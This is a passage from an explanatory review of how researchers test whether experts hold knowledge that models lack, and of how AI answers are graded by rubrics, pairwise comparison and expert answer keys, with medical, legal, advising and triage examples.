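The researchers therefore replaced identical data with a weaker requirement, **algorithmic indistinguishability**. They first choose a class of models, such as all decision trees that ask at most three yes-or-no questions in a row. A group of patients S is indistinguishable to that class if none of its models can predict who in the group will have the outcome. Formally, for every model f in the class,

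|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the model's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together. The patients in such a group may have quite different charts, but they "look the same" to every model in the class.

To find these groups, the researchers train a predictor until no model in the class can improve on it much among patients with similar predicted risks. Each band of predicted risk then forms a group. For the three-question trees, this reduced the 669 groups to seven. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, most clearly in one.

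The approach also shows how much an expert's decisions can improve predictions. Within an indistinguishable group, a model can do little better than give everyone the group's average risk. Adding the expert's decisions lowers the mean squared error by at least four times the square of their covariance with the outcomes, apart from a small allowance for α. In a hypothetical group, half the patients have an adverse outcome. The expert says yes to half of the group, and the outcome occurs in 70% of the patients given a yes and 30% of those given a no. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so the error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

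In the bleeding data, adding the physicians' decisions in all seven groups reduced the error on 724 held-out patients only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital might gain more by consulting physicians only for the groups where they help. For each group it can admit everyone, send everyone home or ask the physician, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies.

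One of these policies consults the physician for only one group of patients and automates 86% of decisions. Its sensitivity was 97.4%, and its specificity was 46.4%, compared with the physicians' specificity of 23.0%. If the 724 patients resembled the whole sample, the policy would have avoided about 100 unnecessary admissions but sent home about eight patients who had an adverse outcome, compared with about one for the physicians. Guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, so a hospital should not adopt this policy. A more cautious policy automatically admits only the 7.6% of patients at highest risk. The physicians had also admitted all of these patients, so the policy would change only the workload. The researchers chose the best policies by their results on these same 724 patients, so the policies would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

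### Information in an image that the models missed

An expert can add to the predictions of a class of models without having any private information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading models at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the answer key. Overall, the three radiologists were no better than the models. But all eight models flagged the same 148 patients (29.6%) as having the condition, and 42 of them did not have it according to the key. The three radiologists correctly cleared 18, 20 and 8 of those 42.

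The radiologists also wrongly cleared some of the 106 patients who did have the condition. The first radiologist judged 107 of the 148 patients correctly, only one more than the models, which classified every patient as having the condition. Her advantage was that she separated patients whom the models had grouped together. The condition was present in 79% of the patients she classified as having it and 49% of those she cleared, and a hospital could use that difference to decide whom to examine again.

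The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so whatever information they used was also in the models' input. The models either failed to extract it or lost it when they reduced their assessment to yes or no. Alternatively, the radiologists may have shared habits with the five colleagues who made the answer key.

The same paper describes a task in which people did have extra information. They looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human judges. Even so, the people's guesses predicted success within every group of photographs that decision trees of up to five questions could not distinguish. These judges were not experts, and none received more than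 12 training examples.

### College advisors

Some experts make decisions to change outcomes. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted ExpertTest to college advising at Georgia State University. In a randomised trial there, students who received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged those at risk, were more likely to graduate. The researchers wanted to know whether the advisors had used information the software lacked.

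The advisors had logged 20 kinds of action, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. The analysis covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. For each kind of action, the researchers paired students with similar data and swapped their records of whether they had received it. They looked for links with bad outcomes as well as good ones, because an advisor may notice that a student is in trouble and help, and the student may still do worse than average.

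After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant link for five kinds of action:

- Developing a degree plan went with higher grades.
- Recommending a timetable went with returning the next term.
- Correcting a timetable, warning about progress and asking the student to make an appointment all went with lower grades.

These five kinds of action made up 67% of all logged actions, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the advisors' actions were "potentially expertly targeted". The estimate is generous because it counts every instance of each kind, even though advisors recommended a timetable to most students by default.

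The researchers set three conditions for an expertly targeted action. It must help the student, the advisor must have chosen it because of information outside the data, and that information must be part of the reason it helped. They prove that no record of data, actions and outcomes can establish all three, because the same record could arise if the action helped everyone equally, or if the advisor recognised which students would do well and the action made no difference.

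The advisors' notes provide some of the missing evidence. One advisor chose classes in nearby buildings for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another noted that a student was in college only because their father had pressured them, and looked for classes that might inspire the student. But much of what the advisors used was explicit and easy to record. Of 166 reasons they gave for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment, which a computer could log. Some links had nothing to do with the advisor's insight, since students who ask for help with next term's timetable are probably planning to come back anyway.

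The data used for pairing also covered only the current term and what was known about students when they enrolled, not their college grades so far. An advisor who looked up last term's grades and acted on them would have appeared to have private information.

### Why text and images are harder

ExpertTest works best when a few coarse variables describe each case, because many cases then match exactly. With richer data, the matches are only approximate, and the expert may respond to the remaining differences. Alur and colleagues (2023) simulated an expert with no private information judging 500 cases, each described by three continuous measurements. When they paired all 500 cases, the test wrongly detected hidden knowledge every time. Using only the closest pairs reduces these false positives but leaves fewer pairs in which to detect real knowledge.

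More data helps less as the number of measurements grows. In their analysis, the guaranteed maximum distance between paired cases shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of measurements. Halving that distance therefore takes 2^d times as many cases, which is eight times as many for three measurements and 512 times as many for nine. Collecting enough cases is impossible for X-rays with thousands of pixels.

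An alternative is to train one model on the data alone and another on the data plus the expert's decisions, and see which predicts new cases better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends such a comparison, using people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for whatever they know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that radiologists' reports added information to each of five chest X-ray models, and that each model added information to the reports. Newer methods, such as those in *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026), can test yes-or-no decisions while accounting for many background variables.

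All these methods need text and images in numerical form, usually as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an AI model produces to represent a text or image. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (Thams and Lundborg, 2026) shows that using embeddings can make an expert appear to have private information. Suppose an embedding of a nursing note keeps the diagnosis but loses a remark that the patient is restless. A doctor who reads the remark is more likely to act, and a restless patient is more likely to deteriorate. Among notes with the same embedding, the doctor's decisions will therefore predict deterioration, even though the doctor used only information in the note.

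When the expert really adds nothing, the size of the false correlation is

|λ| × √(R²(decision) × R²(outcome)).

The embedding leaves some of the variation in the decision and the outcome unexplained. Each R² is the share of that remaining variation that the full text would explain, and λ is the correlation between what the embedding loses about the decision and what it loses about the outcome. If the lost remark accounts for 10% of the remaining variation in both, λ is 1 and the false correlation is 0.10. With 10,000 patients, chance typically moves a correlation by only about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.10 would look like overwhelming evidence, and collecting more cases would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

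Thams and Lundborg tried this with text from a language model, where they knew no real dependence existed. Every embedding they used biased the test, including one made from the internal states of the model that had written the text. They suggest that evaluators set a limit beforehand on how large a false correlation might be, and count only correlations above it. If the limit is 0.10, a correlation of 0.08 is not evidence of private information. Evaluators cannot determine the right limit from the data, although a richer embedding can show that the limit they chose is too low.

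### Testing a current multimodal model

Suppose a current multimodal model reads all of a hospital's notes, vital signs and scans, and the hospital wants to know whether its nurses have information the model lacks. No two patients will have the same files, so the hospital could pair patients to whom the model gives the same risk of infection, say 10%. Alur and colleagues did something similar when they matched the bleeding patients on total score alone. In 1,000 pairs, 36 swaps made the physicians' record worse and 3 made it better, close to the result for matching on all nine items.

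This shows only whether nurses' ratings add to this particular model's predictions, and a better model might find the same information in the files. The hospital could check by asking other nurses to rate the same patients from the files alone. If their ratings also add to the model's predictions, the files contain information the model isn't using. If only the bedside nurses' ratings do, the missing information probably comes from the bedside.

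*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that measuring how well people and a model could complement each other requires independent decisions from both on a representative set of cases. Each nurse should therefore give a rating from 0 to 100 before seeing the model's prediction. Ratings would also make more pairs useful than yes-or-no decisions do. In the bleeding study, physicians admitted most patients, so both patients in a pair often received the same decision. The hospital should run the model several times on each file and average the results, because a single run could give two poorly matched patients the same risk by chance.

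The outcome should be one that the nurse's reaction cannot change. The result of a blood test for infection, taken at the time of the rating, would be better than deterioration, which a worried nurse might prevent by calling a doctor. Every patient would need the test, because testing only those who worried someone would bring back the problem of selective labels.

The number of patients needed depends mostly on how common infection is. In Alur and colleagues' simulations, 150 pairs with different outcomes were enough to detect, about 80% of the time, an expert who ranked 60% of such pairs correctly. With 25 pairs, the expert had to rank about 75% correctly. If 10% of patients have an infection, two patients with the same risk will have different outcomes 18% of the time, so the hospital would need about 830 pairs, or 1,700 patients, to get 150 pairs with different outcomes. If only 1% have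 an infection, it would need about 15,000 patients.

A positive result would not identify what the nurses noticed. As in the sepsis comparison, the hospital could give the model a video of each patient, then pair the patients again by the model's new predictions. If the nurses' ratings still helped, either the model could not use what the video showed, or the nurses were relying on something a camera cannot record.

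## Grading AI answers by written criteria or by comparison

The statistical tests score each judgment against an outcome, such as the result of a blood test, but much expert work has no outcome that measures its quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that a strong legal brief may fail because the facts are bad, while a weak one may win because the law clearly favours its side. Evaluators therefore have experts or AI models grade such work, either against written criteria or by choosing the better of two answers. Written criteria leave out whatever the people writing them could not put into words. Graders who compare two answers can respond to those unstated qualities, but they may also respond to an answer's length or layout.

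### Points for what someone listed

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points. Suppose a client asks for advice on a supply contract before signing it. A lawyer writes the rubric below, and a grader uses it to mark two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the contract renews automatically | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains that there is a cap on the supplier's liability | 3 | 3 | 3 |
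| Cites the clause for each of these | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Proposes new wording for each clause | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cites a clause that does not exist | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 8 |

An answer can earn at most 10 points, so A scores 100% and B 80%. But B also warns that the supplier has promised to deliver in six weeks goods that normally take six months, and advises the client to find out why before signing. An experienced lawyer might think this the most useful sentence in either answer. It earns no points because the rubric's author did not think of it. The author could add a criterion for it after reading B, but the next good point that nobody had listed would still earn nothing.

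HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, works in much the same way. In *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each rubric item has a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a note of whether the answer met the criterion. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric. In *InclusionMed* (2026), Nie, Tang and colleagues ran 22 models on every case eight times, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The scoring adjusts for length because a longer answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more things. They left the original HealthBench out of their index because eight quite different models scored too close together on it.

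Experts can score poorly on criteria that other experts wrote. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Doctors wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other doctors found that these answers met an average of 10 criteria. On a sample of 250 cases, doctors found that answers from 11 AI models met just over half the criteria. The models may have given better advice, but doctors also leave out what seems obvious or unimportant to them, and answers get no credit under a rubric for good judgment about what to omit.

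### Choosing the better answer

In a pairwise comparison, the grader says which of two answers is better, without listed criteria. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at rating one thing on its own. One reason is that a grader in a harsh mood is harsh on both answers, so the mood has little effect on which one they choose.

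To turn many choices into a ranking, evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer a strength, θ, so that

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B)).

Suppose graders prefer A to B in 30 of 40 comparisons and B to C in 20 of 30. The odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C. If C's strength is set to 0, B's is ln 2 = 0.69 and A's is ln 6 = 1.79. The model predicts that A would beat C in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86%, although nobody has compared them. If graders have compared all three pairs, the evaluator chooses the strengths that best fit all the results.

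Adding the same number to every strength leaves these probabilities unchanged. The strengths therefore rank the answers but do not show whether any of them is good enough to use.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) grades AI answers by comparison. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabelled work by AI models and by a human expert, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human expert, and newer models have since passed 50%.

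GDPval's method could detect tacit knowledge, but its tasks mostly do not require it. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, and each prompt supplies the full context. The professionals who grade the work may still notice qualities they could not have listed, but the benchmark does not test whether a model can pick up the kind of cue a nurse notices at the bedside.

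### Lawyers who tried both methods

To find out which method recognises quality better, researchers need answers whose quality ranking they already know. Yang and colleagues created such answers for 30 legal tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test set belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour and preparing questions for a client interview.

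Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the level for six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience checked that the differences resembled those in the work of junior lawyers. The researchers generated 50 versions of each answer at each level so that the results would not depend on a single unusually good or bad text.

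Fifty-one practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience graded the answers. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers, one from each level, with Harvey's expert-written rubric, or compared three such answers in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Yang and colleagues then ranked the three levels within each task and calculated the rank correlation with the intended order, which runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

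| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys: average rank correlation | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Attorneys: share of single judgments in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Attorneys: median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| GPT-5.4: average rank correlation | −0.250 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4: share of single judgments in the intended order | 42.7% | 59.9% |

For rubrics, a single judgment here means checking which of two answers got the higher score, with half credit for a tie.

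The rank correlations make the gap between comparisons and rubrics look larger than it is for any single judgment. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and they are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, so pooling modestly accurate comparisons produces a nearly perfect ranking. Pooling helps rubrics much less because their single judgments were barely better than chance, and adding graders will not help if the rubric gives the levels similar scores.

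Harvey's rubrics often did this. When the researchers compared two answers from different levels on a single criterion that awarded points, the answers tied about three-quarters of the time. An excellent answer beat an intermediate one in 14.1% of these comparisons and lost in 10.5%. Some rubrics had as few as two criteria. The researchers also examined the 84 items in five rubrics and found that 80% concerned one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. A rubric that focuses on completeness has little chance of rewarding nuance.

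Deductions caused a further problem for GPT-5.4. It gave excellent answers slightly more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4 on average) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), so their average total was lower. Without deductions, it ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference for the attorneys.

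Seven other AI graders also recovered the intended order better by comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it in 89.0% of single comparisons, compared with 46.5% when using the rubric. Beating the attorneys by this much doesn't necessarily make an AI grader a better judge of legal work, because there was a much easier way to get the order right.

### Longer answers

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so a grader who ignored the law and always chose the longer answer would almost always have matched the intended order.

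Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent answer but replaced the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The share of pairs in which the attorneys preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurt it, then at equal length it would win 57.0% of the time, the midpoint of the two figures. Length would then account for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above guessing, or about two-thirds. This estimate is rough, since the data are compatible with a share anywhere from 43% to 94%. Rubric scores achieved 54.2%, not far below 57.0%, but on a different mix of pairs, and they may depend on length too.

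Preferring a longer answer is sometimes reasonable, because careful legal analysis often needs more words. But the attorneys may not have read closely enough to tell careful analysis from padding. Half of the original pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more, and the median comparison took less than two minutes. The attorneys saw each answer in two comparisons, which saved some reading, but Yang and colleagues accept that shortcuts such as favouring the longer text may explain part of the speed.

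The results by experience also give little support to the idea that comparison worked by drawing on tacit knowledge. If it had, the most experienced attorneys should have gained the most from it. Attorneys with 20 or more years of practice matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, against 50.6% with rubrics, while those with four to seven years went from 55.5% with rubrics to 74.3% with comparison. The most experienced group had only seven attorneys, so the difference between the groups may be chance. Those seven may also have had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt, in which case their tacit knowledge would have counted as error.

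### Objections from a review of legal grading

In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ranking answers by quality. Nagl objects that JudgmentBench's quality levels were created by prompting, which raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers cover different issues, and one may be thorough but imprecise. A rubric can record such differences, which a comparison reduces to one choice.

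Yang and colleagues tested mixtures of strong and weak qualities on 1,500 pairs and found a similar advantage for comparison, 58% against 45%. But the only grader was GPT-5.4, so we do not know what attorneys would have done.

Nagl also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. JudgmentBench therefore shows only that comparison beat one company's rubrics. Rubrics with criteria for judgment and nuance might have done much better.

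Comparative grading is biased by the answers' position as well as their length, according to Nagl. The shoppers who favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings showed a similar bias. Evaluators can offset position bias by showing each answer first half the time. If a grader chooses the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, each answer will then win 50% overall. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) balanced positions this way when it used a small Gemini model to grade GDPval tasks. The model's verdict on whether the AI system had lost matched that of human experts in 23 of 32 cases.

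Evaluators cannot easily remove the effect of length, because cutting an answer may also remove substance. AI graders may also favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this bias was already known in grading by comparison, but nobody had systematically studied it in rubric grading.

### Substance or polish

An expert who prefers an answer that scores lower on the rubric may have noticed something valuable that the rubric omits, or may simply like the layout, and the preference alone is not enough to tell which.

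The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 45% to 48% when the work was a PDF, spreadsheet or presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, so polish may have won it many comparisons. But the plain-text tasks came from different occupations and may have been harder for Claude in other ways. Layout can also be part of doing the task well, since a client may need slides that are ready to show.

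Graders may also have recognised whose work they were reading. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A rubric makes it easier to find out what a score depends on. Nie and colleagues found that the ten best models in their index did worst on HealthBench Professional criteria about gathering and clarifying information, meeting a median of 66% by weight. Developers can work on that weakness, which they could not have identified from a list of wins and losses.

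A rubric can also set a fixed standard. Nagl argues that a student who fails an exam is owed reasons, and that the grade should not depend on who else took it. The same applies to a hospital deciding whether an AI system is safe to use, because a comparison between two answers that both recommend a dangerous dose still produces a winner.

But a fixed standard is useful only if the grader applies it well and the rubric covers the errors that matter most. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI grader, given the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Adding up points for details can hide a mistake that an expert would consider serious enough to fail the answer.

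### Combining criteria and comparison

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to have graders choose the better answer and then explain why. GDPval's experts did this. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted their explanations and found that models lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Such explanations are useful, but a grader swayed by an answer's layout may sincerely believe they chose it for its analysis.

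*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) combines a rubric with comparison. An AI grader marks whether each answer meets each criterion and also judges which answer meets it better. This could break many of the ties in JudgmentBench, where both answers may have met a criterion but one handled it better. The method would still miss the warning about the delivery date in the supply contract.

There is little evidence that adding a rubric improves a comparison, or that adding a comparison improves rubric grading. GDPval's automated grader receives a rubric along with the two pieces of work it compares. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time, but these figures do not show how much the rubric contributed. Nagl cites a study of four American law school exams in which GPT-5 used the professor's rubric either to score answers or to compare them.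 Comparing answers worked no better than scoring them.

Criteria can also come from the answers themselves. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has an AI model write criteria based on the differences between two answers, then compare the answers on each criterion. This could pick up the delivery warning, because only one answer contains it. But the model has to recognise that the difference matters, and AI models are not yet good at choosing the criteria that experts would. *Rubricon* (2026) had the best results of the methods it tested, but its average correlation with experts' rubrics across four benchmarks was only 0.428.

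Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for overall quality and requiring graders to give a written reason for any they award. This would give the delivery warning some credit while limiting how much a grader's taste can change the score. Nobody has yet tested it on legal answers.

An evaluator can also use comparisons to look for criteria missing from a rubric. For the supply contract, the evaluator would collect pairs of answers with equal rubric scores and have an editor give both the same layout and roughly the same length. Lawyers would then compare them, with each answer shown first half of the time. If the lawyers consistently preferred one, the evaluator could replace a passage in it with neutral text of the same length and ask other lawyers to compare the pair again. If the preference disappeared when the delivery warning was replaced, the warning had probably caused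 the preference, even if no lawyer had mentioned it. After checking that implausible promises tend to precede trouble, the evaluator could add a criterion for spotting them.

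## Answer keys made from expert judgment

When lawyers choose the better of two answers, evaluators can use those choices as an answer key and give an AI system a point each time it makes the same choice. Often no other key is available. Nobody can find out whether a rejected research project would have succeeded, and the outcome doesn't settle whether a medic should have treated an injured attacker before his victim. Because experts don't have to explain their choices, the key can contain tacit knowledge. It also contains their mistakes, and disagreement among experts limits the score that even a perfect system can get.

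### How disagreement limits a score

Suppose that each question has two possible answers, one better than the other, and that experts pick the better one 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. The table shows what happens if one expert writes the key.

| Who answers | Picks the better answer | Matches the key |
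|---|---|---|
| A perfect system | 100% | 80% |
| Another expert | 80% | 68% |
| An exact copy of the key's author | 80% | 100% |
| Someone guessing | 50% | 50% |

A system can score above 80% only by reproducing some of the author's mistakes. The key also makes differences in judgment look smaller. A system that picks the better answer with probability m matches the key with probability 0.2 + 0.6m, so a ten-point increase in m raises its score by only six points.

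Adding experts makes the answer key more accurate if their mistakes are independent. If each expert is right on 80% of questions, the majority of three is right on 89.6%, and the majority of five on 94.2%. But if all of them learned the same false rule, and it gives the wrong answer to one question in ten, a panel of any size will get those questions wrong. A perfect system could then score no higher than 90% against the key, and the experts' close agreement would make the key look more accurate than it is.

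### Partial credit from a panel

Medical schools use the script concordance test, which incorporates disagreement among experts into its scoring. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. The test-taker rates how much that fact strengthens or weakens the case for the diagnosis or treatment, usually on a five-point scale. A panel of clinicians answers the same questions first. The panel's most common answer earns a full point, and every other answer earns the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most common one.

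In the case of the man with belly pain and a possible blocked artery, the new fact is that he stopped taking his blood thinner last month. Ten doctors might answer as follows.

| Effect on the diagnosis | Doctors | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly less likely | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slightly more likely | 5 | 1 |
| Much more likely | 4 | 0.8 |

The ten doctors who wrote the key would average 0.84 on this question, so a candidate who always gave their most common answer would score above that average.

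McCoy and colleagues gave language models this kind of test in 2025. According to PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they assembled 750 questions from ten datasets covering several countries and specialties. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often did worse than senior residents (doctors near the end of their specialist training) and attributes this to overconfidence. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview did worse than the older GPT-4o, despite having done better on other medical tests.

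These models are now old, but the reversal still needs explaining because o1-preview had outscored senior doctors at writing out its reasoning. It may have been good at explaining a diagnosis but bad at judging how much one new fact should change it. The scoring rule could also have produced some of the reversal. A model that answered "much more likely" whenever most doctors answered "slightly more likely" would lose points each time, whether it was overrating the evidence or only using the word "much" more freely than the doctors do. A candidate who never chose either end of the scale could also do well on many questions without weighing the strength of the evidence.

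Probabilities would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model estimates the chance of a blocked artery at 10% before seeing the fact about the blood thinner and 60% afterwards. If about 25% of such patients turn out to have the condition, the model gave the evidence too much weight. If about 60% do, a panel that thought the fact made only a slight difference was wrong.

The rule also cannot distinguish a rare insight from a mistake. If nine doctors answer "no change" and the tenth answers "much more likely" because she has treated dozens of these patients, her answer earns one-ninth of a point, the same as if she had misread the question.

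### Research proposals that experts disagree about

AI safety researchers have to decide which projects are worth months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models make the same choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 project proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored the three proposals for each question, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

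Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a colleague from the other pair only 53% of the time. If one proposal was better and all the researchers were equally good at spotting it, this implies that each was right about 62% of the time. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%, but agreement among judgments that researchers called strongly confident was 68%, compared with 59% for confident judgments made beforehand. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions others would share, though the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

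Baig and colleagues therefore built the key from confident judgments made after discussion, and kept only pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a human would do, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher in the other discussion pair and compared the two scores. The higher-scoring proposal matched the key 77% of the time. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, that researcher agreed with the key 83% of the time.

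The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60% of pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. The models lost accuracy partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 got only about four of the 18 right.

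Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, raised two objections to *TASTE*. One reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion from either side.

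Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A correction can settle disagreements like these. In another 23% they expected different things of a technique or of future AI systems, which later evidence might settle. But in 21% they valued importance, novelty and practicality differently, and there may be no better answer to record in the key for those cases.

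### What 92 pairs can show

A score near 50% on 92 independent pairs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so someone guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%.

Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range, and it was the highest of 19. If all 19 systems guessed independently, the highest score would average about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not guessing. With more time to reason, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models tested this way improved in both versions. But both versions used the same 92 pairs, so the two results are not independent.

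Chance could explain the 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. The margin of error is about 13 points if the pairs are independent, but it grows to 19 points, more than the gap itself, if the overlap makes them only as informative as half that many independent pairs.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues describe both as at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. These results do not show that the two models have worse judgment than Fable 5, because 50% and 60% are too close to distinguish with so few pairs. They also give no evidence that doing well on general tests carries over to judging proposals. A score well under 40% would mean that a model had noticed a difference between the proposals researchers liked and the ones they did not,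 but consistently preferred the wrong ones. This could happen if the model paid too much attention to the original question.

Reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 1,070 independent pairs. That is feasible at ten minutes per proposal, but the researchers would have to be specialists in the topics they judged. The researchers who scored proposals for TASTE sometimes judged topics outside their specialty.

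### Triage without a right answer

In a mass-casualty incident, two experienced medics may treat the same casualties in a different order without either being wrong. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the In the Moment programme to build AI systems for such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) borrows an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so evaluators can check whether a program's line falls within the range of the radiologists' lines.

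Matching the spread of experts' decisions is too weak a test. If half of all medics would treat an injured attacker before his victim, a system that tossed a coin would match the medics as a group. But an individual medic who puts the victim first in one case will probably do so in the next. The programme therefore scores a system on how closely it matches one person.

To describe a person, the researchers needed a list of attributes on which medics differ. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, took theirs from earlier research and from cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts. There were six:

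- sticking to protocol
- treating people alike whatever their group or past actions
- avoiding risk
- staying with a current patient instead of moving to a new one
- favouring patients who behaved well
- saving as many people as possible

Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 scenarios in which each choice reflected a high or low level of an attribute. The evaluator gives the system a target, such as high fairness, and counts how often it picks the matching choice. The evaluator tests both high and low targets, and Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the two results as an overall score. A system that always chose the fair option would score 100% on high-fairness targets and 0% on low-fairness targets, so its overall score would be zero.

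Their best model was a version of Llama 2. Without a target, it matched about half of the high choices and half of the low ones. When its instructions described the attribute and several of its answers were combined into one, it matched 83% of the high choices and 86% of the low ones. Hu and colleagues meant the link between choice and attribute to be obvious to a human reader, so the scenarios were easy in that respect. The result shows that a model can follow a stated priority, but not that it can recognise one that a medic has never put into words.

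A real medic has a mixture of priorities, which the researchers estimate from the medic's choices in test scenarios. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, which built some of the systems, describes how a system then imitates the medic. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the medic's profile. For example, a medic might score 0.2 for favouring the deserving and 0.7 for favouring her own unit, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one option rates 0.8 and 0.5 on these attributes and the other rates 0.1 and 0.6, their straight-line distances from her profile are 0.63 and 0.14, so the system picks the second option.

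This method can capture priorities that the medic could not have stated, because it relies on her choices. But it reduces her judgment to a few numbers on attributes someone else named. She might move towards one casualty because his breathing sounds wrong, but a written scenario does not contain that sound and her profile has no attribute for it.

### Whether medics would hand over the decision

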